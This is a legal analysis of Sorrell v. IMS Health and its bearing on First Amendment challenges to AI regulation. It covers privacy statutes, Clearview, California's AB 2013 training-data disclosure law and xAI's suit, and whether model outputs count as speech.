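# Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) and free-speech challenges to AI regulation

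## What the Court decided in 2011 and how broadly it can be read

On 23 June 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* to strike down a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of records showing which drugs individual doctors prescribe. The dispute concerned drug marketing, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, stated in much more general terms that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment, the part of the U.S. Constitution that protects freedom of speech.

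Data companies have relied on that sentence ever since, and opponents of AI regulation now do too. An AI model learns from information (its training data), produces information (its output) and, once trained, consists of information (its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output). Opponents argue that if information is speech, a rule on any of these is a rule on speech, and a court should review it far more strictly than a rule on car parts. Determining how much of this argument *Sorrell* supports requires some care, because Kennedy's broadest sentence did not decide the case.

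The test a court applies often decides a free-speech case. For most economic laws, the court asks only whether the legislature had a rational basis for acting, and the law nearly always survives. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass, because the government must show that it narrowly tailored the rule to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny falls between the two and requires a substantial or important interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny called the Central Hudson test, named after a 1980 case, to limits on commercial speech, meaning advertising and similar speech tied to a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be drawn to achieve it. "Heightened scrutiny", the phrase Kennedy used in *Sorrell*, covers any test harder to pass than rational basis.

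Courts tend to apply stricter tests to laws that are content-based or speaker-based. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. A speaker-based law burdens some speakers but leaves others free to say or use the same thing. Courts are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination, where the government takes a side in an argument.

### The trade in prescription records

Drug companies send sales representatives, called detailers, to doctors' offices with samples and medical studies. Because the visits are expensive, companies mostly use them to promote patented brand-name drugs with high profits. A detailer who knows what a doctor already prescribes can choose whom to visit and what to say. Pharmacies have this information because they receive the prescriber's name with each prescription. Many sold this prescriber-identifying information, with patients' names removed,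 to firms such as IMS Health, which analysed it and leased reports on doctors' prescribing habits to drug manufacturers. The trial court found that the manufacturers were essentially these firms' only paying customers.

The case concerned § 4631(d) of a 2007 Vermont statute, which contained three prohibitions. Pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell prescriber-identifying information or let anyone use it to market a prescription drug, and drug manufacturers and marketers could not use it in their own marketing. All three prohibitions applied unless the doctor consented. The statute made exceptions for health care research, checks on whether prescriptions followed insurers' preferred-drug lists, educational messages to patients about treatment, and law enforcement, among other things.

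The same act paid for a programme to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including about brand-name drugs whose patents had expired. In setting out its reasons, the legislature found that marketing programmes had goals "often in conflict with the goals of the state", a finding that later badly damaged Vermont's case.

Three data firms and an association of brand-name manufacturers sued. They lost at trial but won in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont. It held that the First Amendment protects even "dry information". The First Circuit had already rejected challenges to similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine. In the New Hampshire case, it treated the records as a commodity with no more claim to free-speech protection than "beef jerky". The Supreme Court took Vermont's case to settle the split.

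### Kennedy's opinion

Kennedy first noted that researchers could still buy the records and that insurers, journalists and the state itself could use them, while detailers could not buy, receive or use them. He concluded that the law was content-based because it singled out marketing, and speaker-based because it singled out drug manufacturers. He read the legislature's findings as proof that this was the aim. He also called the law's practical effect viewpoint discrimination, because Vermont could supply the records to academic groups promoting generic drugs while the companies arguing the other side could not get them. The law was therefore subject to heightened scrutiny.

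Vermont argued that heightened scrutiny did not apply because, among other reasons, the statute merely regulated commerce. Kennedy agreed that a rule aimed at commerce or conduct may incidentally burden speech without violating the First Amendment. A ban on race-based hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, an ordinance against outdoor fires can cover flag burning, and antitrust law can forbid agreements even though people make them in words. But Vermont's law was aimed at particular content and particular speakers, he wrote, so its burden on speech was more than incidental.

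Vermont also argued that the records existed only because the law made pharmacies collect them, and that the statute therefore merely limited access to a kind of government information. Kennedy answered that the records were in private hands, and that a person's right to speak is at stake when the government restricts how they may use or share information they already have.

Vermont also argued that selling, transferring and using the records is conduct, not speech. Kennedy replied that the Court had already held the creation and dissemination of information to be speech, and he cited three cases: *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about a taped telephone call played on a radio show; *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), about beer labels; and *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), about a credit report. He saw "a strong argument" that prescriber-identifying information is speech too. Vermont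 had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, but Kennedy found "no need to consider that request in this case" because the statute would fail even if the records were "a mere commodity". He compared it to a law that forbids trade magazines to buy or use ink, which would plainly be an attack on the magazines even though ink is not speech.

Kennedy declined to choose between the commercial-speech test and a stricter one for judging Vermont's justifications, because he thought the result would be the same under either. He required Vermont to meet only the minimum that Central Hudson demands.

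Justice Kennedy assumed that doctors have an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential, but the statute hardly served that interest, because pharmacies could share the records with anyone for any purpose except marketing. The consent rule did not fix this, because it gave doctors what he called a "contrived choice" between letting anyone use the records and letting only the speakers Vermont favoured use them. Doctors who felt harassed by detailers could decline to see them, as many did.

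Vermont's other aim was to lower health costs and improve public health by reducing the influence of brand-name marketing. Kennedy accepted that these goals might be proper but rejected the means, which was to make one side of a debate less persuasive. He wrote that the fear that people will make bad decisions if they hear truthful information cannot justify a content-based burden on speech, especially when the listeners are trained physicians. Vermont never claimed that detailing was false or misleading.

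One passage in the privacy discussion has remained influential. Kennedy suggested that Vermont might have done better with a law that allowed sale or disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances", and he gave the example of HIPAA, the 1996 federal statute behind the privacy rules for medical records. He wrote that such a law "would present quite a different case", but did not say that it would be valid.

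### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, dissented and viewed the statute as ordinary economic regulation. He argued that it neither forbade nor required anyone to say anything. In his view, it withheld data that would have helped companies tailor their sales pitches, and that data existed only because regulators required pharmacies to collect it. He would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the state's legitimate regulatory aims, and given those aims considerable weight.

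Breyer worried more about what triggers heightened scrutiny, because regulation is full of distinctions based on content and speaker. Electricity regulators oversee what companies say, but only about electricity. A drug company may not suggest an unapproved use of its product to a doctor, though an independent researcher may warn the doctor against that use. A car dealer who obtains credit scores to arrange loans may not use them to find new customers. If such distinctions trigger a demanding test, Breyer argued, judges will second-guess a lot of routine rule-making, as they did in the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when courts struck down economic laws they thought unwise. He wrote that, at best, the majority had opened "a Pandora's Box of First Amendment challenges".

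Breyer also thought that Vermont's law passed the Central Hudson test. The record contained no evidence that the data circulated widely in Vermont, where a separate rule already barred pharmacists from revealing it to unauthorised people, or that anyone there had used it to promote generic drugs to individual doctors. He found the majority's suggestion of a HIPAA-style rule odd, because under Central Hudson courts consider whether a *more limited* restriction would do the job, and a general confidentiality rule restricts more. He was right about that, so the majority's preference for the wider ban makes sense only if the main flaw in Vermont's law was its one-sidedness. The dispute over the meaning of *Sorrell* begins with that reading.

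### Two readings

The broad reading starts from Kennedy's sentence that creating and passing on information is speech, and infers that a rule limiting who may collect, sell or use information limits speech. Nearly every such rule names a kind of information, such as health records or home addresses, which makes it content-based. Kennedy quoted the Court's statement in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) that content-based rules are "presumptively invalid". On this reading, the government must therefore justify almost any limit on the use of information under a demanding test. The best-known academic defence of this position is "Is Data Speech?", a 2014 article by the law professor Jane Bambauer. TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank that filed a brief against Vermont's law in 2011, takes the same position.

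Neil Richards, another law professor, defends the narrow reading, on which the Court struck down the law because it discriminated between speakers and messages. Butler, Iorio and McBrien (2025) develop this reading in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, written for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. They argue that the Court assumed the records were a mere commodity and protected the detailers' sales message. The records mattered because they helped the detailers to make that message, much as ink helps a magazine, and a state may not cut off such a tool to hinder a message it dislikes. Where a state limits the flow of data without favouring any message, they conclude, *Sorrell* does not trigger the First Amendment at all. Kennedy's remark about information as speech is, in their view, dicta, a comment that the result did not depend on and that binds no later court.

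The narrow reading describes the holding better. Because Kennedy left Vermont's request for an exception undecided, nobody can cite *Sorrell* as a ruling that every sale or use of data is speech. A company arguing for that position has to rely on older cases, and all three that Kennedy cited involved one party giving information to another. None of them settles whether a firm speaks when it processes data internally and shares it with no one. Kennedy also wrote that privacy measures need not always avoid content-based rules, which is hard to reconcile with treating every privacy law that names a category of data as suspect.

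Butler and colleagues, however, read the decision too narrowly when they say that only viewpoint discrimination triggered scrutiny. Kennedy wrote that a speaker- and content-based burden was by itself "sufficient" to trigger it, and he presented viewpoint discrimination as something worse that Vermont had also done. He cited the precedents about ink and newsracks as examples of a speaker-based burden and a content-based ban, but Butler and colleagues describe them as cases of viewpoint discrimination. He also described a *rule* that information is speech and an *exception* that Vermont wanted. The Court did not decide whether to recognize that exception, so a state that relies on it still has to persuade a court to create it.

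### Privacy law since *Sorrell*

Most privacy statutes have not faced the many successful challenges that Breyer warned of. Butler and colleagues list rulings that rejected free-speech attacks on the federal Video Privacy Protection Act, a Michigan law on video-rental records, Maine's online privacy law and parts of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They are advocates, so their list leans towards rulings that upheld privacy laws, but the reasoning in those rulings is fairly consistent. Judges treated the sale of personal data as speech of private concern with a purely commercial motive and applied, at most, the test for commercial speech. They took that approach largely from two cases older than *Sorrell*, *Dun & Bradstreet* and *Trans Union v. FTC* (a 2001 appeals ruling on marketing lists).

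The hardest current test is *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform*, a challenge by data brokers to New Jersey's Daniel's Law. New Jersey passed the law in 2020, after a man found the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge, and killed her son, Daniel Anderl, there. The law lets judges, police officers, prosecutors and their families notify a business to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The business then has ten business days to comply and faces damages of at least $1,000 for each violation, according to *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault* (Wildstein, 2026). FIRE, a free-speech group, reports on its case page, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, that nearly 20,000 officers assigned their claims to a single company, Atlas. FIRE also objects that the law applies even to addresses that anyone can still find in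 public records.

Under the broad reading, Daniel's Law is presumptively unconstitutional because it names a type of information and forbids people to publish it. Butler and colleagues reply that the law favours no message or speaker, and that data brokers only supply material for other people's speech. They add that if naming a category of data were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, HIPAA would be presumptively unconstitutional too.

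In November 2024, the trial court refused to dismiss the suits. According to *"Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses and Phone Numbers of Certain Officials* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court did not apply strict scrutiny. It instead used an analysis from *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) and *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), cases about punishing the press for printing truthful facts. It also read the statute as requiring at least negligence, to avoid a constitutional problem.

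The data brokers appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, which heard argument in July 2025 and focused on that last point. According to Klein Moynihan Turco, a law firm that advises data marketers, the judges noted in an order that if the law imposed liability without fault, part of it might be unconstitutional under any level of scrutiny. They asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what the statute meant. On 12 August 2026 that court answered unanimously that a plaintiff seeking actual damages does not have to prove any state of mind, and it left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that in September the Third Circuit refused to pause discovery while it considers the challenge. No ruling on constitutionality had appeared by early December 2026. The court may well decide the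 case on the question of fault, which would leave the dispute over *Sorrell* unresolved.

Other courts have split. In April 2026 a federal court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law as applied to a campaign fundraising firm, even though it accepted that the law regulates political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). In August 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny to West Virginia's version and struck down its damages provision. Troutman's *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the provision let people sue without first giving notice and without showing that the publisher knew of any violation. The Fourth Circuit affirmed on 27 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the panel faulted the statute for restricting speech based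 on its subject matter and for making data brokers liable in too many circumstances. New Jersey's law may survive a similar challenge because it requires notice, but it is weakened by having no fault requirement, as West Virginia's was.

### Three questions to put to a rule

Kennedy's reasoning and Breyer's objections to it yield three questions that a court can ask about any rule on information, including a rule on AI.

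1. **Does the rule target information, or something else?** A law against discriminatory hiring or price-fixing may burden speech incidentally. A law that forbids people to sell or use a set of facts is much harder to describe that way, and whether every such use counts as speech is the point *Sorrell* left open.
2. **Does it single out content or speakers?** Vermont let researchers, insurers and its own officials use records that it denied to drug marketers, and that alone was enough for heightened scrutiny.
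3. **Does it fit its purpose?** Vermont said it was protecting confidentiality, yet it let pharmacies share the records for any purpose except marketing.

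## Rules on training data: limits on use and duties to disclose

A legislature can regulate training data by limiting what developers collect and train on, or by making them tell the public what they used. A limit on use resembles the Vermont law in *Sorrell* because it restricts what a company can do with information it has or could get. A duty to disclose forces a company to speak, so courts judge it mostly under a separate line of cases on compelled speech.

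### Limits on use: the Clearview cases

The closest rulings on such limits concern Clearview AI, a New York company that copied billions of photographs from public websites and used software to convert each face into a set of measurements called a faceprint. A customer, usually a police department, uploads a picture of a stranger, and Clearview returns matching pictures with links to their source pages. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in an Illinois state court under the Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law that bars private companies from collecting a person's faceprint without notice and written consent.

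Clearview asked the court to dismiss the case. It said it was gathering public information, analysing it and reporting the results, and it cited *Sorrell* to argue that creating and disseminating information is speech. The ACLU replied that taking someone's faceprint is conduct.

Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson denied Clearview's motion in August 2021. She agreed that making faceprints to identify people deserved some First Amendment protection. But the process mixed speech with conduct, and Illinois regulated it without regard to any message, so she applied the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. That test requires the state to have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict speech no more than that interest requires. She held that the Illinois law passed because it protects people's control over identifiers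 they can never change and lets companies make faceprints of anyone who consents. Clearview objected that it could not ask billions of people for permission. The judge answered that the company had caused this problem itself by creating the faceprints first, without regard to whether every state allowed it.

Vermont, the state that lost *Sorrell*, had sued Clearview in March 2020 under its general consumer-protection law. Clearview raised a free-speech defence there too. In September 2020 Judge Helen Toor treated the state's claims as content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and let most of the case continue.

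Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss in trial courts, so their decisions bind no other court. The ACLU and Clearview settled the Illinois case in May 2022, before any appellate court could review the ruling. Still, the Illinois ruling shows how a limit on the use of data can survive a challenge that invokes *Sorrell*. The court accepted that Clearview's data processing is partly speech, but ruled against the company because the law imposed the same requirement on nearly every company that wanted a faceprint. The law does exempt banks and government contractors, which a judge less sympathetic to it might have treated as favouring some speakers over others. The result also depended heavily on the subject matter. A faceprint is made to identify one person, whereas a language model mostly learns from text in order to produce more text, so a state that restricted training on public web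 pages in general would have a weaker privacy interest to justify the restriction.

### An example: patients' chatbot logs

Suppose a state bans companies from selling patients' chatbot logs for training advertising models but lets them sell the same logs for university research. The three questions drawn from *Sorrell* show where such a rule is vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

This rule targets information directly by forbidding the sale of a particular set of records, unlike a general law, such as one against fraud, that affects records only incidentally. The state could argue that logs are raw material for an industrial process, but Vermont made a similar argument when it called prescription records a commodity, and Kennedy replied that its law would fail even if they were.

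The rule also singles out speakers and uses, since it lets universities buy data that advertisers may not. Vermont's law made almost the same distinction, which Kennedy thought was enough to require heightened scrutiny. A court could also read the rule as an attack on a message if the legislature justified it by finding that targeted advertising persuades patients to choose expensive treatments. Findings about patient confidentiality would give a challenger much less support for that argument.

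Whether the rule fits its purpose depends on who else may buy the logs. If insurers, employers and hedge funds can all buy them, the state will struggle, as Vermont did, to show that it is protecting confidentiality. If the state bans every sale except for research, with safeguards for patients' identities, the law looks more like the HIPAA-style rule that Kennedy described as "quite a different case". The state also has a stronger interest than Vermont, which was protecting information about doctors' professional habits in records without patients' names. A chatbot log contains a patient's own account of an illness, and deleting the name may not hide who wrote it. A ban aimed only at advertisers would therefore probably fail, but a general ban with a research exception would have a fair chance of surviving.

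A law could instead require the patient's consent for every use of the logs beyond the conversation itself. A company could still call that law content-based under the broad reading of *Sorrell*, because it names a type of information. But advertisers and universities would face the same rule, and a patient who refused would keep the logs from all of them, which avoids the "contrived choice" that Kennedy criticised in Vermont's consent provision. Illinois built its faceprint law in much the same way. Researchers would lose data too, which supports Breyer's view that it is odd for a state to improve its legal position by restricting more.

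A consent law would also apply to a company that trains a model on its own logs without selling them. *Sorrell* did not decide whether processing data internally is speech, so the company would first have to persuade a court that training is speech.

### What California makes developers disclose

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adds no restrictions on the data developers may use for training.

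The summary must cover twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints the list from the court's ruling:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, as a range or estimate if need be, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
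- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose

The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft, as well as national security and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

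Nobody yet knows how much detail "high-level" requires. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from such a summary whether a model was trained on a particular drawing, and the statute does not expressly require a list of individual works. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, have also posted disclosures. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it.

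### The Zauderer test and its limits

California's best defence is the Zauderer test, the lenient standard for laws that make businesses disclose facts. It comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own service.

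A disclosure rule passes if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and if the rule is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most rules that qualify for this test survive it, and disputes are usually about whether a rule qualifies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the law on that question as increasingly unsettled.

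Some judges and companies would limit the test to its original setting, correcting misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position. Courts have also applied the test to labels showing where meat comes from and to warnings about mobile-phone radiation, neither of which corrects misleading advertising. The phone case, *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), matters most here because it is a Ninth Circuit decision, and that court's rulings bind federal trial judges in California.

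The word "uncontroversial" has been difficult to apply since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion, to give notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortion services. The Supreme Court refused to apply the test to these notices, observing that abortion is hardly an uncontroversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

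The speech must also be commercial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, racism, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges thought a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But having to describe its practices in the state's categories forced a company to take positions on fraught political questions, so the judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

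Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing disclosures that inform users about how a product works from those that imply the product is harmful or convey the government's own judgment. No court has adopted this distinction as a rule, but it fits the cases fairly well, and most of AB 2013's disclosure topics are of the first, legally safer kind.

### xAI's claims and the use it makes of *Sorrell*

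xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case against it continues. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that its terms are too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment in two ways.

The content claim is the more substantial of the two free-speech arguments. xAI argued that a law making a company say something it otherwise wouldn't changes the content of its speech, and that a content-based law must pass strict scrutiny. It relied on *NIFLA*, *X Corp.*, and *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), where the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much money reached the charity. In its motion, xAI overstated *NIFLA* by presenting it as a strict-scrutiny case.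 The Court there found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny and did not apply strict scrutiny.

xAI based its viewpoint claim partly on the exemptions. It said California had decided that training data for security, aviation or military models is important enough to keep secret, but that data for a creative-writing model is not. It also quoted a state Senate analysis of the bill, according to which transparency would help "identify and mitigate biases". xAI argued that California wants to see the data so it can push developers towards models whose outputs it prefers.

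*Sorrell* appears only at the end of this argument and nowhere else in the motion. xAI took Kennedy's sentence about Vermont's stated purpose, that the law was "aimed at a particular viewpoint", and applied it to AB 2013. The comparison is weak because Vermont's legislature wrote its objection to drug marketing into the act and then withheld a tool from one side of an argument about drugs, while the developers AB 2013 exempts are not on the other side of any argument with xAI. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also thinks the claim based on the exemptions looks weak, and adds that the statute does not require developers to report on bias.

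xAI cites *Sorrell*, but its main argument comes from the compelled-speech cases and does not depend on it. Parts of Kennedy's opinion might even help California, because he objected to a state keeping truthful information from listeners for fear of what they would do with it, and AB 2013 gives listeners more information.

The other side makes equally little use of the decision. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, cites it once, pointing to Breyer's dissent for a list of cases that treat privacy as an important state interest.

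### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area, refused the injunction. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between AI models on the market. Someone who wants a model for medical questions, for instance, might reasonably ask whether it was trained on medical data, and he did not consider that question political.

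Bernal rejected the viewpoint claim because nothing in the statute suggests a plan to regulate or censor models based on their training data. He pointed out that a phrase xAI had quoted from a Senate analysis, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labour federation supporting the bill. That point doesn't address the other line xAI quoted from the same analysis, about identifying and mitigating biases. The nonprofit cites that line in its brief as evidence of California's legitimate interests. It answers xAI by treating bias as a technical fault, such as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes is wrong about weekends. Much of what engineers call bias fits this description, but in a legislative document the word can also mean political or social bias.

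The judge said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as the Zauderer test requires. But he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter Central Hudson test.

Even under that test, xAI did not show that it would probably win, as it had to do to get an injunction. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than necessary, and he concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

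Bernal does not discuss *Sorrell* in the long passages of the ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints. His choice to apply *Central Hudson* is the most doubtful part of the decision. As the nonprofit points out in its brief, the Ninth Circuit decided in *CTIA* that *Zauderer* applies even where the state is not trying to prevent deception. A trial judge in California cannot adopt a narrower view just because the Supreme Court might do so.

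The choice between Central Hudson and Zauderer matters because it is unclear how much detail a "high-level" summary must include. If a page as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, xAI would have trouble arguing that the burden is severe, but California would find it harder to prove under Central Hudson that consumers learn much. If the state requires more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade-secret objection would be more serious. California would have much less to prove under Zauderer.

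### The appeal

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its main argument there, as the nonprofit's brief recounts it, is that the disclosures are not commercial speech, since they do not propose a sale and xAI has no economic motive to make them. The brief replies that a tobacco company has no economic motive to print health warnings either. This seems right. If a company's reluctance took a disclosure outside commercial speech, the category would cover only the disclosures that nobody needs to compel.

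xAI has a better point about the two topics that ask for a purpose. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's "intended purpose", and why it cleaned or modified them. The nonprofit sees no controversy in why developers clean data. Often there is none, as when they remove duplicates. But a developer that filters out hate speech or propaganda would have to say so, and that comes closer to the reports in *X Corp.* than the brief allows. AB 2013 still differs in an important respect, because the developer chooses its own words and the state supplies no list of disfavoured subjects.

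California calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and wants the court to use the lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state, saying on its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard of review. xAI wants strict scrutiny. Outside this case, in a March 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) also argued that compelled-speech requirements typically trigger strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle.

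The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is relevant because the statute says that a summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

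A ruling on California's climate-disclosure laws may indicate how courts would treat duties to disclose training data. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Requiring a company to describe its own training data looks more like the emissions reporting that the court allowed.

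The level of scrutiny the judges choose may matter more than whether xAI gets its injunction. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny would endanger nearly any disclosure law, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. The choice could also affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess risk, which involves more judgment than the disclosures AB 2013 requires.

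## Rules on what AI models produce

A law on the text, images, scores or recommendations a model produces comes closer to regulating speech than a law on the data that went into the model. A person who wrote the same words as a chatbot would usually have full First Amendment protection, but courts have not settled how much it matters that no person wrote the chatbot's answer.

### The argument from *Sorrell*

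Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, and he did not specify who or what must create it. This wording can be used to argue that a model's output is speech, because the model creates information when it answers a question and the company that runs it disseminates that information by sending the answer to a user. If the argument is right, a law that forbids or requires particular outputs must pass a demanding test.

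In *Sorrell*, people supplied, analysed and used the records, and the three precedents Kennedy cited also involved people informing other people. Nobody asked the Court whether information is speech when no person composed it or read it before it reached the user, so it proves little that Kennedy did not say the creator must be a person.

Justice Kennedy's comparison with ink is more useful to AI companies, because it covers any tool that a state withholds from speakers it disfavours. If a state let one side in a referendum use chatbots to write leaflets but not the other, the restriction would fail under this reasoning even if a chatbot's output were no more speech than ink is. *Sorrell* therefore helps most where a state cuts off outputs to hinder particular human speakers or messages, but it does not show that a machine's output is itself speech.

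Defenders of AI speech can also rely on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, neither of which depends on *Sorrell*. Barthold (2026) makes both arguments in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, and cites *Sorrell* only for Kennedy's remark that facts are the starting point for much important speech. Even there, Kennedy values facts for what people go on to say with them.

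### The right to receive information

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the rights of the addressee, an American who wanted to read a Chinese magazine. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, partly because of consumers' interest in the information.

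Barthold argues that these cases protect a chatbot's user in the same way, giving the user a right to read the answer and judge it, whatever its source. He adds that regulating the company instead of the user does not avoid the problem, citing *Smith v. California* (1959). There the Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book whose contents he might not have known, because booksellers who feared punishment would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.

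This argument answers part of the missing-speaker objection. *Lamont* did not depend on whether the Chinese magazine's publisher had constitutional rights, so a reader may have rights even when the speaker has none. But the magazine had human authors, as did the books, leaflets and advertisements in the other cases. Barthold accepts that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak, but he replies that it has also treated hearing as valuable in itself. He is right, though the Court has never had to apply that idea to words without an author.

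The argument from a right to receive information also needs a limit. Credit scores, smoke alarms and recommended rents all give people information. If every rule on them had to survive strict scrutiny, courts could strike down much ordinary regulation.

### The developer's editorial choices

The other free-speech argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

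AI developers make comparable choices. They select training data, train the model towards some kinds of answers and away from others, and decide which requests it should refuse. Barthold's best example is from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced racially diverse Nazis and Founding Fathers. Critics attributed the pictures to Google's decisions, and Google changed the system.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote separately about AI. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice when a company asks a large language model to decide which posts are hateful and remove them. She left the question open, but lower courts have since used her opinion to deny or doubt First Amendment protection. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards.

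Barthold replies that the law does not require a person to have chosen each item. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they had let in almost everyone and edited nobody's message. He also points to Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land. The parade is the better comparison, because Pollock meant to make each painting and looked at it before he showed it, while a developer never sees most of its model's answers.

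The editorial argument therefore depends on what the state is regulating. If a legislature requires models to give the official account of an election, it overrides a decision the developer made or could have made about how its product treats politics. A law that makes a company pay for a false medical instruction the company tried to prevent less clearly overrides an editorial choice.

### Can there be speech without a speaker?

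Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no human communicates anything through a typical output. The system can produce almost any statement, and its developer does not know in advance which ones it will produce. The user asks a question but does not write the answer. Salib accepts that people use these systems to speak and listen, but he would give outputs at most the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening.

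In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further, arguing that AI output is not speech because the model means nothing by it and the developer does not intend any particular sentence. They compare black cloth on a factory floor, which is not speech, with a black armband worn to protest against a war, which is speech because the wearer means something by it. As support, they cite developers' own statements that outputs do not represent the company's views. They conclude that users have no right to receive the output, since it is not speech. In their view, what a user then does with it is protected, because the user does intend to communicate.

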